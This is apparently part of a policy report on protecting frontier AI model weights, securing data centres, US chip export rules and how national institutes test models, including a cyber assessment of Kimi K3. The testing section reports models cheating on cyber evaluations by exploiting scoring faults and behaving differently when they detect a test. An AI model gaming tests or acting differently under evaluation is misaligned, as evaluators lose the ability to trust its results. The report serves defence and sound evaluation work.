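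### Where developers stand

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 to manage the risks of more capable models. Most risk management of this kind is still voluntary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protection for the weights, including early limits on outgoing data. These measures were meant mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers.

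On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify the report. ProtoThema says companies at this level can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

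*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below SL3, which goes further than the other accounts. Mehta also reports that Anthropic, in its own August 2026 risk report, admitted gaps in its protection against insiders and state attackers, so for Anthropic, at least, the evidence does not come only from unnamed sources.

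Anthropic responded that countering advanced state attackers required more investment and co-operation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Neither company gave a security level in the replies as ProtoThema reported them.

By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier developer. The Meta and Mistral leaks counted by RAND were different, since they reportedly began with people who had received a copy legitimately. The press reports of December 2026 describe weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic but mention no theft.

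The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the weights are safe. According to RAND, most intrusions by skilled and persistent attackers go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### What a host country can do

A country that hosts a closed foreign model has to protect its copy at least as well as the developer protects its own, or thieves will probably target the country's copy instead.

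RAND's rules make it hard to give a local operator a full role. At SL3, no third-party service can access the weights, and SL4 also bans third parties from the protected site. One solution is for the local company to provide the building, electricity and guards while the developer controls the decryption keys. The developer's system would release a key only to chips verified to be running approved software. The local company could then switch the model off but could not easily copy it.

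The developer also has to consider whether the host government might take the weights. RAND warns that companies find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. A government that wants to host frontier models could pass a law against forcing operators to hand over weights, and could let the developer inspect the site. These commitments are more credible where courts can enforce them against the government.

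A host government can also vet local staff and warn the operator about foreign intelligence activity. It should agree with the developer in advance on who can cut the connection when an alarm sounds. A 39-hour delay is much less useful if the local operator has to wait for permission from a head office in another time zone.

Model weights are easier to protect in a data centre that hosts only inference, because customers just need to send requests to the model and receive answers. RAND has produced a design for secure inference data centres.

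### What a regulator can do

The European Union can impose security duties on foreign developers because they want access to its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty in the Act applies either way.

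A company that signs must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These have to include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The company also commits to:

- keeping a register of all devices and locations that store the weights
- encrypting the weights in storage and during transfer
- restricting the software and people that can reach the weights
- checking the backgrounds of people with access
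- testing its defences, including through attack exercises

These duties are broadly similar to SL3. The company must also consider any other attackers it expects, which leaves it some room to decide how seriously to take the threat from states.

The code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for most weaker models, since a thief could get something better for free. But a model can be weaker overall and still be unusually good at something dangerous, such as hacking, so whether the exemption is safe depends largely on how the company compares the two models.

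The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and it issued information requests that month. A company that gives false information can be fined. Requests like these could help officials judge a company's security, which is hard to do from outside. They could ask how many copies of the weights exist, how many people can make another, and what the last attack exercise found. The Commission would need its own experts or an outside team to check the company's answers. It would also have to guard those answers, because they could help someone steal the weights. RAND recommends treating the details of weight protection as sensitive at SL4 and above.

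A country with a smaller market could write similar duties into government contracts or make them a condition for approving a data centre. It should list the measures it wants, because a contract that requires only "SL3" could lead to disputes. RAND intended its levels as guidance and says they are not a complete standard or a system for checking compliance.

### What the owner of a national model can do

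The weights of a published model, such as South Korea's A.X K1, do not need to be kept secret. SL2 is probably enough for an unreleased model that is weaker than the best open ones, unless its weights could reveal confidential training data.

If a small model does need strong protection, its size makes the weights easier to steal. At 4 bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Sending the file out over a network would take 35 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second, or just under an hour at 10 megabytes a second. RAND warns that limits on outgoing data may stop being practical if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities. The owner of such a model would have to rely more on encryption, confidential computing and strict access controls.

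Staffing may be a harder problem than equipment. RAND's guideline for SL3 is a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the organisation, whichever is larger, and for SL4 it is about a hundred people. Many national AI projects could not spare a team that size. RAND thinks small and medium-sized organisations are probably better off relying on large, trusted platforms than building their own security systems. For many countries, that would mean relying on an American cloud company, and some of them started a national model to depend less on such companies. Several countries could instead share one protected site and one security team.

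RAND generally advises organisations to get one security level working properly before spending heavily on the next. An owner with little money could start by removing stray copies of the weights, giving staff physical security keys for logging in, and recording every use of the weights.

Owners of open models also need to check that nobody has tampered with the copies in use. RAND recommends keeping a protected master copy of the software that guards the weights and regularly comparing the working versions with it. Owners could do the same with the weights themselves. South Korea, for example, could publish a digital fingerprint of A.X K1 so that any ministry could check its copy before using it. The check takes few resources and would reveal altered weights, which encryption and access limits at the developer's site cannot do once the model is public.

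## How AI data centres are secured

Encryption, access limits and alarms all run on chips in a building that needs electricity, cooling and repair staff, and that is subject to some government's laws. Attackers who cannot reach a model's weights through software may try the hardware or the people who maintain it. Those who only want to stop the service can ignore the software and attack the power supply.

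### The strikes of 1 March 2026

In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Fires broke out, and the water used to fight them ruined more equipment. The authorities cut the electricity, and Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that AWS then had to wait for permission to restore it.

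Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Although this is one side's account in a war, it gives other host countries a reason to ask which foreign customers use their data centres.

AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that the remaining data centres can take over when one fails. This seemed to work in the first days after the Iranian strikes, and AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited.

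That judgement lasted until April, when a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and exceeded what the backup design could withstand. Most customers had moved elsewhere before the announcement, some using backups.

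Six months into the outage, more than 130 computing services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and AWS had restored just five in each location, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

Zones less than 100 kilometres apart are reasonable protection against a fire or a local power cut, but they offer little protection in a war, when the same enemy can reach all of them. A backup in another country would have survived the strikes, but many governments want sensitive data to stay at home. The UAE generally has strict rules of this kind and had to let some organisations move data abroad afterwards. A government could decide in peacetime which records may go abroad, and keep encrypted copies of them in a friendly country.

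Model weights are less exposed to this kind of loss than customer data. A developer that runs a closed model in the Gulf still has the original at home, so if the Gulf copy is destroyed, the developer loses chips and service but not the model. But a ministry that keeps its only copy of a locally adapted model in one region could lose that model permanently.

### Hardening against drones and missiles

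AWS had guards, fences, cameras and alarms at its sites, but AP notes that such measures are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Brookings says an operator could add reinforced buildings, underground halls, drone jammers and air defences. All of these are expensive, and Brookings doubts they would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the walls.

AI data centres are harder to defend than the buildings Iran hit. They tend to be much larger, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, mostly because of the chips. At that price, the five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi, within about 200 miles of Iran, would cost at least $250 billion. Emirati officials have suggested building underground and placing drone defences nearby. During the war Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE, so a defence that stopped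 99 per cent of them would still have let at least 28 through.

About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets in the Gulf, and then threatened a $30 billion data centre in the UAE, part of the Stargate initiative. The attack never came, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* recounts. Investors have reacted in different ways. In September OpenAI still had not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus, but Microsoft was building a 200-megawatt site in the same emirate. Microsoft and Amazon also planned to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

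For most host countries, location probably matters more than reinforced buildings. A country far from any likely enemy gets much of its protection against strikes from distance alone. One within range of a hostile neighbour can spread its capacity over several smaller sites, which limits the damage from any one strike but means there are more sites to guard.

### Power and cooling

An attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling equipment, which often stand outdoors. Racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and Help Net Security reports that racks above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. If the coolant stops flowing, the chips must shut down quickly or they will overheat.

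AWS says its data centres have duplicate water, power and internet connections. Duplicates help only if a single failure can't disable both. Two power lines that meet at the same substation will both go down if the substation fails, and backup generators need fuel deliveries in a crisis. Duplication is difficult for large AI sites because they use so much power. Project Rainier, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, and few electricity grids could replace a connection of that size at short notice.

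Hackers can also attack the computers that control power and cooling. Such an attack leaves less evidence of who did it than a drone strike does, so it would appeal to a state that wants to avoid retaliation. It is good practice to keep these controls off the office network and the internet. The host government can contribute more to this defence than the operator, since it regulates the grid and often owns part of it.

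### Tampered parts and management networks

An attacker may compromise a data centre before it opens. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, warns that spies could build hidden access into chips, cables, cooling units or power equipment before anyone installs them. It describes parts made in China as especially risky, though not the only risky ones, and recommends that Western governments find out which parts come from there and buy them elsewhere.

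That advice is easier for the United States to follow than for a small country. Nearly every leading AI chip follows an American design, and a small country ordering a few thousand chips has little power to demand changes or see the blueprints. It can still refuse unsigned updates, buy from more than one distributor and test randomly chosen parts in a laboratory, which several countries could share.

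Finished hardware can also leak secrets without any tampering. In a *side-channel attack*, someone measures a machine's power use or electromagnetic signals to work out what it is calculating, and can recover the keys that unlock encrypted weights. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, but chipmakers keep their designs secret, which makes it hard for independent researchers to check.

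Technicians manage the servers over a separate network. Each server usually contains a small extra computer, the *baseboard management controller*, which lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. The controller keeps working when the main machine is off, and ordinary security software does not monitor it. Someone who takes over the management network could reach thousands of servers at once. They could also send model weights out through it, so a limit on outgoing data must cover this network as well as the main one.

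IAPS argues that private companies will spend too little on security because part of the harm from a theft would fall on others. It also says that security features are cheaper to design in than to add later, and that a few, such as shielded rooms, may be impractical to retrofit. This matters most for countries approving large sites now.

### Neighbours and landlords

Many organisations rent space in a shared building, which is called *colocation*. It accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). Tenants share power, cooling and network connections, and landlords seldom reveal who the other tenants are. Short-term contractors frequently replace servers. A tenant or technician with regular access could hide a listening device near someone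 else's rack or swap a component for an altered one. Flaws in shared software also sometimes let one customer see into another's system.

Shah, a former US Commerce Department official, and Feldman worry mainly about American and Chinese companies renting space in the same buildings in Southeast Asia. They cite no case of one tenant stealing another's model weights, and the largest training clusters often have a single tenant. The risk is more immediate for a ministry or small developer that rents a few racks. Such a tenant can ask for a private locked room, choose its own technicians, and require the landlord to disclose the other tenants. A host government could make that disclosure a legal requirement wherever public bodies rent space.

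The owner of the weights may worry about the host government itself. Brookings notes that a state may be legally able to make companies hand over data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws do not always match American interests. A host could also use a large site as leverage in an unrelated dispute, because moving it would be slow and expensive. Brookings has so far only listed these risks and plans to estimate how likely they are in later papers. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centres abroad, funds the project.

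The same leverage is one of the attractions of hosting the site. But if a host used it even once, developers would become reluctant to keep their best models there.

### What existing standards leave out

Governments usually require a recognised security standard, such as ISO 27001 or the control lists of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than writing their own rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined whether the most common standards suit a data centre that trains frontier models. It found them sound for the systems they were written for, but with six gaps.

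| Gap | Why the usual controls fall short |
|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Standards concentrate on data entering and leaving. In training, most data moves between chips, too fast to inspect on the way |
| Management systems | One break-in can spread across the whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | Operators have to trust many more parts, from a small number of suppliers |
| Checkpoints | These saved copies of a partly trained model are also portable copies of its weights |
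| Detection and response | Monitoring tools cannot keep up, and every pause to investigate wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security and signals | Few standards require shielding against electromagnetic leaks outside classified sites |

The checkpoint gap affects sabotage as well as theft, because restarting from an earlier checkpoint undoes sabotage only if the attacker has not altered that checkpoint too. The foundation therefore wants operators to guard checkpoint storage as strictly as their most sensitive systems.

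Its main advice is to keep the existing standards and add an *overlay*, a supplement that explains how to apply each control to AI clusters and what to do where a control does not work. It suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems. Countries outside the United States could also do this because the NIST lists are public. Doing so would be much quicker than writing a new standard.

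The analysis covers only sites that train frontier models and have a single owner and tenant. Few countries without leading AI developers have such a site. A site that only runs models moves less data between chips and saves no checkpoints, so the security gaps in those two areas are smaller. The gaps involving management systems, firmware and leaking signals remain, and they are worse in shared buildings.

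IAPS goes further and calls for a dedicated standard for AI data centres, starting with today's best practice and later rising to a level that would stop attacks by advanced states. Governments could then name it in contracts and export rules. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which appeared in May, is one attempt at the top level. It covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers. It describes a network that has no connection to the outside world but can join several sites through encrypted links. The weights stay in *weight enclaves*, more isolated areas that must each fit inside one building. Staff who need to move more data out of an enclave than its limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives.

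### RAND's design for an inference data centre

A company that follows the SL5 standard can develop and train models inside the closed network, but it cannot serve the public from there. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site that only runs finished models and is designed to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The design combines three techniques.

The first security measure is strict partitioning. Engineers divide the site into separate systems with separate jobs, so that someone who breaks into one does not gain access to the others. For instance, the system that receives outside requests does not need to store the AI model's weights.

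*Data diodes* connect the partitions. A diode's hardware physically limits data to one direction, whereas ordinary firewalls rely on software. A simple version is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, and no hacker can make the sensor send light back. An inference site has to receive requests and return answers, so it needs at least one link each way. The incoming link cannot carry weights out, so defenders can concentrate on the outgoing one.

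Finally, engineers use *formal verification* on the rules for passing data between partitions. They specify mathematically what the system may do, then prove that the design meets the specification for every possible message. Ordinary testing covers only the messages that somebody thought to try. The proof is only useful if the specification is right, and it doesn't protect against a bribed technician or a chip that differs from its design. Simple systems are easier to prove correct, so RAND leaves out every feature the site does not need, down to the circuits.

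RAND says operators could build such a site now with proven technology, although in its 2024 guide it judged SL5 out of reach. The narrower task probably explains much of the change, since a site that never trains a model doesn't need researchers, experimental code or large internal data flows. RAND also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so it is saying that the components work and has not tested a finished building.

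These security measures make the data centre less convenient to use, because connections are limited, the software is fixed and few people may enter. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints rule out many other uses. Fixed software is especially inconvenient when developers release new models every few months, because each replacement must go through the same careful checks.

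### The European proposal

The SL3 or SL4 data centres that CFG proposes for Europe, whether national or shared, would be more flexible. Besides running models for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, they would train new models, test risky ones in isolation and provide reserve computing power in a crisis.

| | RAND's inference site | SL5 standard | CFG's European sites |
|---|---|---|---|
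| Security level | SL5 | SL5 | SL3 or SL4 |
| Main work | Running finished models | Development, training and internal use | Training, testing and running sensitive models |
| Link to the outside | Limited, through one-way links | None, apart from encrypted links to other approved sites | Left open |
| Likely owner | A government, or a company serving one | A frontier developer | One European state or several together |

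SL3 suits these jobs because training and testing need new software every week, which RAND's design does not allow. But SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, and CFG expects the users to be armed forces and intelligence services, the targets foreign states care about most. SL4 looks like the minimum for them. One answer would be an SL4 site for most of the work, with a small unit built to RAND's design for the few models whose theft would do the most damage.

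CFG asks for staff with security clearances, regular attack exercises by independent teams, and processors with built-in controls on their use. It proposes connecting the sites to the EU's public AI supercomputer programme as a restricted tier for national security work. It also mentions research on *federated learning*, in which several sites train a model together without pooling their data.

Sharing a site would be the hardest part to get right. Every partner would want its own people inside, and each extra person with access could be a spy. The partners would have to accept one another's background checks, and the strictest government would probably set the terms. CFG says that shared sites need carefully designed governance, but not who would hold the encryption keys or whose law would apply. The partners would have to settle both before choosing a location.

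Each of these sites would also need chips, and most of the chips would come from American companies.

### The rule that tied chips to security

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for AI Diffusion. It required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three groups.

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy without limit.
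- About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal.
- Everyone else got a quota. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) names India, Israel, Poland and the UAE among these middle-tier countries.

The quota limited *total processing performance* (TPP), the combined computing power of the chips. Each middle-tier country could have 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 16,000 TPP, so the quota allowed roughly 50,000 of them. A country that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as many.

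Companies could avoid the quotas by becoming *validated end users*, which meant meeting American security and reporting requirements. A qualifying company from a middle-tier country could obtain more than six times its whole country's ordinary allowance. American and allied companies could get permission to build almost anywhere, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* reports that they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. They could place no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group.

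The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that the aim was to allow these weights to be stored abroad only under strict security conditions. According to Shah and Feldman, one condition was to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data.

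This would have made building a secure data centre the way for a middle-tier government to get more chips. But in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal repeal did not come until November 2026. Because the quotas were never enforced, nobody can tell from experience whether they would have raised security standards or driven buyers towards Chinese chips. The older licence requirements, which cover most of the Middle East, stayed in force throughout.

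### The terms of the Gulf deals

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with one country at a time. In May 2025 it announced agreements on AI data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, was to receive a first delivery of 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

More is public about the Emirati security terms. The US and UAE governments signed an assurance agreement, and the state-backed company G42 built what it calls a *regulated technology environment* to comply with it. Talal Al Kaissi, head of G42's cloud division Core42, says this environment has physical controls to stop chips going missing and "logical" controls on who can use them. He says the US government and Microsoft, a G42 shareholder, heavily influenced the design. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), he calls it the gold standard,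 a phrase he credits to the State Department. His company profits from the arrangement, and these descriptions are too general to match to a security level.

In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into the group of its closest export partners, but some imports of advanced chips still need a licence. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, those who can now import them without one are Emirati government agencies (including the armed forces), eight American companies (such as Microsoft and OpenAI), and other companies that the Commerce Department approves after examining their record.

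G42 and Core42 received approval for 270 days, until April 2027. They must then either become "U.S. companies" or obtain fresh approval. Export control specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a clause and did not know how to satisfy it. Becoming a U.S. company might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. If Washington insists on a sale, the UAE will have to choose between keeping its supply of chips and keeping control of the company it founded to become an AI power.

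The July rule applied only to the UAE. Exports of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia still need licences, and American officials can attach security conditions to each one.

### The US chip rules in force now

The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in third countries because they cannot buy them. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That many H200s could hold around sixty copies of Kimi K3 for inference but are far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid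 the limit by splitting the work between them.

Data centres have to find out who owns and controls their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that if a site will not share the results, US officials will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs a US licence if it later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. Operators that already have such customers have 90 days to get one.

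The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of smuggling. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries but must file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can, which is a problem for a government that wants a national alternative.

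About 40 other countries already needed licences. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will judge case by case any applications under the new data-centre control. France, Germany and Japan can still buy chips for their own use without a licence, as long as they do not rent too many to Chinese companies.

The November rule deleted the control on model weights along with the rest of the Diffusion framework. American export rules closely regulate who may use chips abroad, but they no longer set general conditions for storing closed weights there. Protection for the weights depends on the developer's own policy, contracts, individual licences and agreements like the Emirati one. A host country that wants to reassure developers has to offer strong security itself, because the general American rules will not require it.

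### Who operates, inspects and switches off a site

The company that owns the chips usually runs the site, as AWS does in Bahrain and Core42 does in Abu Dhabi. Inspection is split among several parties. The host country can enforce its own building, labour and security laws. US regulators have no jurisdiction over a building abroad, but they can demand records as a condition of allowing chip sales to it. The developer can include a right to inspect in its contract. None of them necessarily sees everything, and the host country may not learn what a foreign inspector found unless it has negotiated for a copy of the report.

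Several parties can stop a site from working:

- The operator can shut down the machines.
- The developer can withhold the keys that decrypt its model, which leaves the chips free for other work.
- The host government can cut the electricity, as the authorities did after the March strikes.
- The US government can order an American developer to withdraw a model, or refuse to license new chips and replacements.

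American restrictions on access to AI take effect at very different speeds. Withdrawing a model can take hours, while a ban on new chips leaves existing ones running until they wear out or become too outdated. A country that fears losing access can prepare for a withdrawal by keeping a downloaded open model ready to run on the same chips.

Restarting a data centre can be harder than shutting it down, because everyone able to shut it down may have to agree to the restart. A host and an operator can agree in advance who will declare a building safe after a fire or an attack, and how quickly. In March, AWS's engineers had to wait for a building to be declared safe while their customers' services were down.

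## How a country tests AI models it did not build

Even if a secure data centre protects a model from theft, the host country still has to find out what the model can do. Developers publish their own test results, but a government can hardly check them unless it can run tests itself. Several states have therefore set up *testing institutes*, public bodies that measure what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. One of the most active is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British technology ministry. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

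### What a testing institute needs

An institute first needs access to models. Anyone with an account can query a closed model, but the developer's filters block many dangerous requests, so a model may score low because of the filters rather than because it lacks the ability. Some developers switch these filters off for AISI. Most outside evaluators get less access, and often little time or technical information.

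The compute an institute needs depends on whether the model is closed or open. A closed model runs on the developer's chips, so the institute needs only servers for the test itself and money to pay for its requests to the model. An open model has to run on chips the institute owns or rents. For Kimi K3, that means more than a dozen Nvidia H200s. An institute that cuts tests short to save money will tend to underestimate the danger. AISI found in 2026 that *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, appeared more capable when evaluators let them use more compute.

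For hacking tests, institutes also build *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses for the agent to attack. They run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems. A new institute does not have to write all of this software itself. AISI gives away its testing framework, Inspect, and in June 2026 it released more of the tools behind its evaluations. Singapore offers a framework called Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name.

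Assembling a testing team takes time. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its ministry had one AI researcher when the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Besides programmers, a team needs people who can judge which tasks would matter to a real attacker. AISI argues that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack. Staff who draw on that expertise need security clearances, and vetting also takes time.

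### From a threat to a score

In July 2026 the international network of testing institutes published guidance on running automated tests, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). Suppose a government worries that criminals will use a new model to break into a ministry. Following the guidance, an institute would work roughly like this:

1. It decides what the test is for, such as whether to warn ministries about the model.
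2. It defines the ability it wants to measure. This might be turning a known software flaw into a working attack, leaving out other skills such as tricking staff.
3. It chooses tasks that require this ability and are neither too easy nor too hard, and checks whether the model may have seen the answers in training.
4. It tries different instructions and settings on some of the tasks until the model performs as well as it can. Evaluators call this *elicitation*.
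5. It runs the final version several times on tasks it has held back, and keeps complete logs.
6. It compares the automatic scores with human judgements on a sample, and reports the result with its margin of error.

Holding back some tasks prevents evaluators from tuning their instructions to the questions that produce the final score. NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and the rest for scoring, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. On a benchmark with 41 tasks, that split would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, so a small institute may have to choose between holding tasks back to keep the test fair and scoring on all of them to get a more precise result.

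Evaluators also have to read the transcripts, because a model may get full marks without doing the task, by finding the answer online or exploiting a fault in the scoring. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and the transcript won't necessarily show that it detected this.

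Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore calls test results lower bounds. A model that solves 60 per cent of a set of tasks will probably solve a similar share of new tasks drawn from the same set, but this result is a much weaker guide to what the model would do in a real ministry.

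The guidance covers only the simplest tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of whether a model makes people better at dangerous work. A security ministry would care most about these omitted tests. The network's members plan to turn to agents next.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 gave evaluators a chance to compare an open model with the best closed ones. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model.

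One test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 scored only on the earlier stages of an exploit and never reached the final one, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

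The second test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best closed American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven.

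Ten attempts are very few. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to estimate what range of true success rates would fit such a result. For a share *p* of successes in *n* attempts, the 95 per cent interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For one success in ten, this becomes:

(0.1 + 0.192 ± 1.96 × 0.136) ÷ 1.384 = 0.02 to 0.40

| Completed attempts | Success rate in the test | 95 per cent interval |
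|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3) | 10% | 2–40% |
| 6 of 10 (closed model) | 60% | 31–83% |
| 7 of 10 (closed model) | 70% | 40–89% |
| 10 of 100 (imaginary) | 10% | 6–17% |

The first two intervals overlap, so the completion counts alone do not show that the true rates are far apart. According to Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as one against six about 6 per cent of the time. The figure for one against seven is about 2 per cent. The closed models' lead is more convincing because the step counts and ExploitBench results also show it, but its size remains uncertain.

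An attacker can also try more than once. If the true success rate is 10 per cent, ten independent attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. That chance would be 18 per cent if the true rate were 2 per cent, and over 99 per cent if it were 40 per cent. These figures assume that nobody notices the failed attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so attacks on a well-run network should succeed less often than the figures suggest.

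Cost is unlikely to deter anyone from retrying. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 estimate from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, though no public model could finish the simulation at the time.

The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal without special access, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the closed models is therefore probably smaller than the difference in their scores. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it access. Many local councils and clinics run similar networks.

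### Why open models can be tested without permission

Once an open model's weights are public, an institute can download them, run any test as often as it likes, and retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. The developer cannot refuse access or quietly change the version being tested. CAISI says it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in the month of its release.

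The Kimi K3 assessment lacked some of these advantages because it came out a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An institute that missed the July tests can now repeat or extend them.

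Evaluators who run a model themselves can make it perform worse without noticing, for example by using rounded weights or a wrong setting. NAAIMES recommends comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

The developer of a closed model decides whether the institute can test it before release, whether to remove its filters, and how long access lasts. The terms of use may forbid hacking, even against a simulated target. The developer's government can also intervene, as the United States did with its order of June 2026.

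A serious drawback of testing without permission is that it usually starts after the model has been released. If the result is alarming, nobody can recall the weights, and the institute can only warn defenders what to expect. Before release, an open model's developer can refuse access, as any other developer can.

### How the institutes compare

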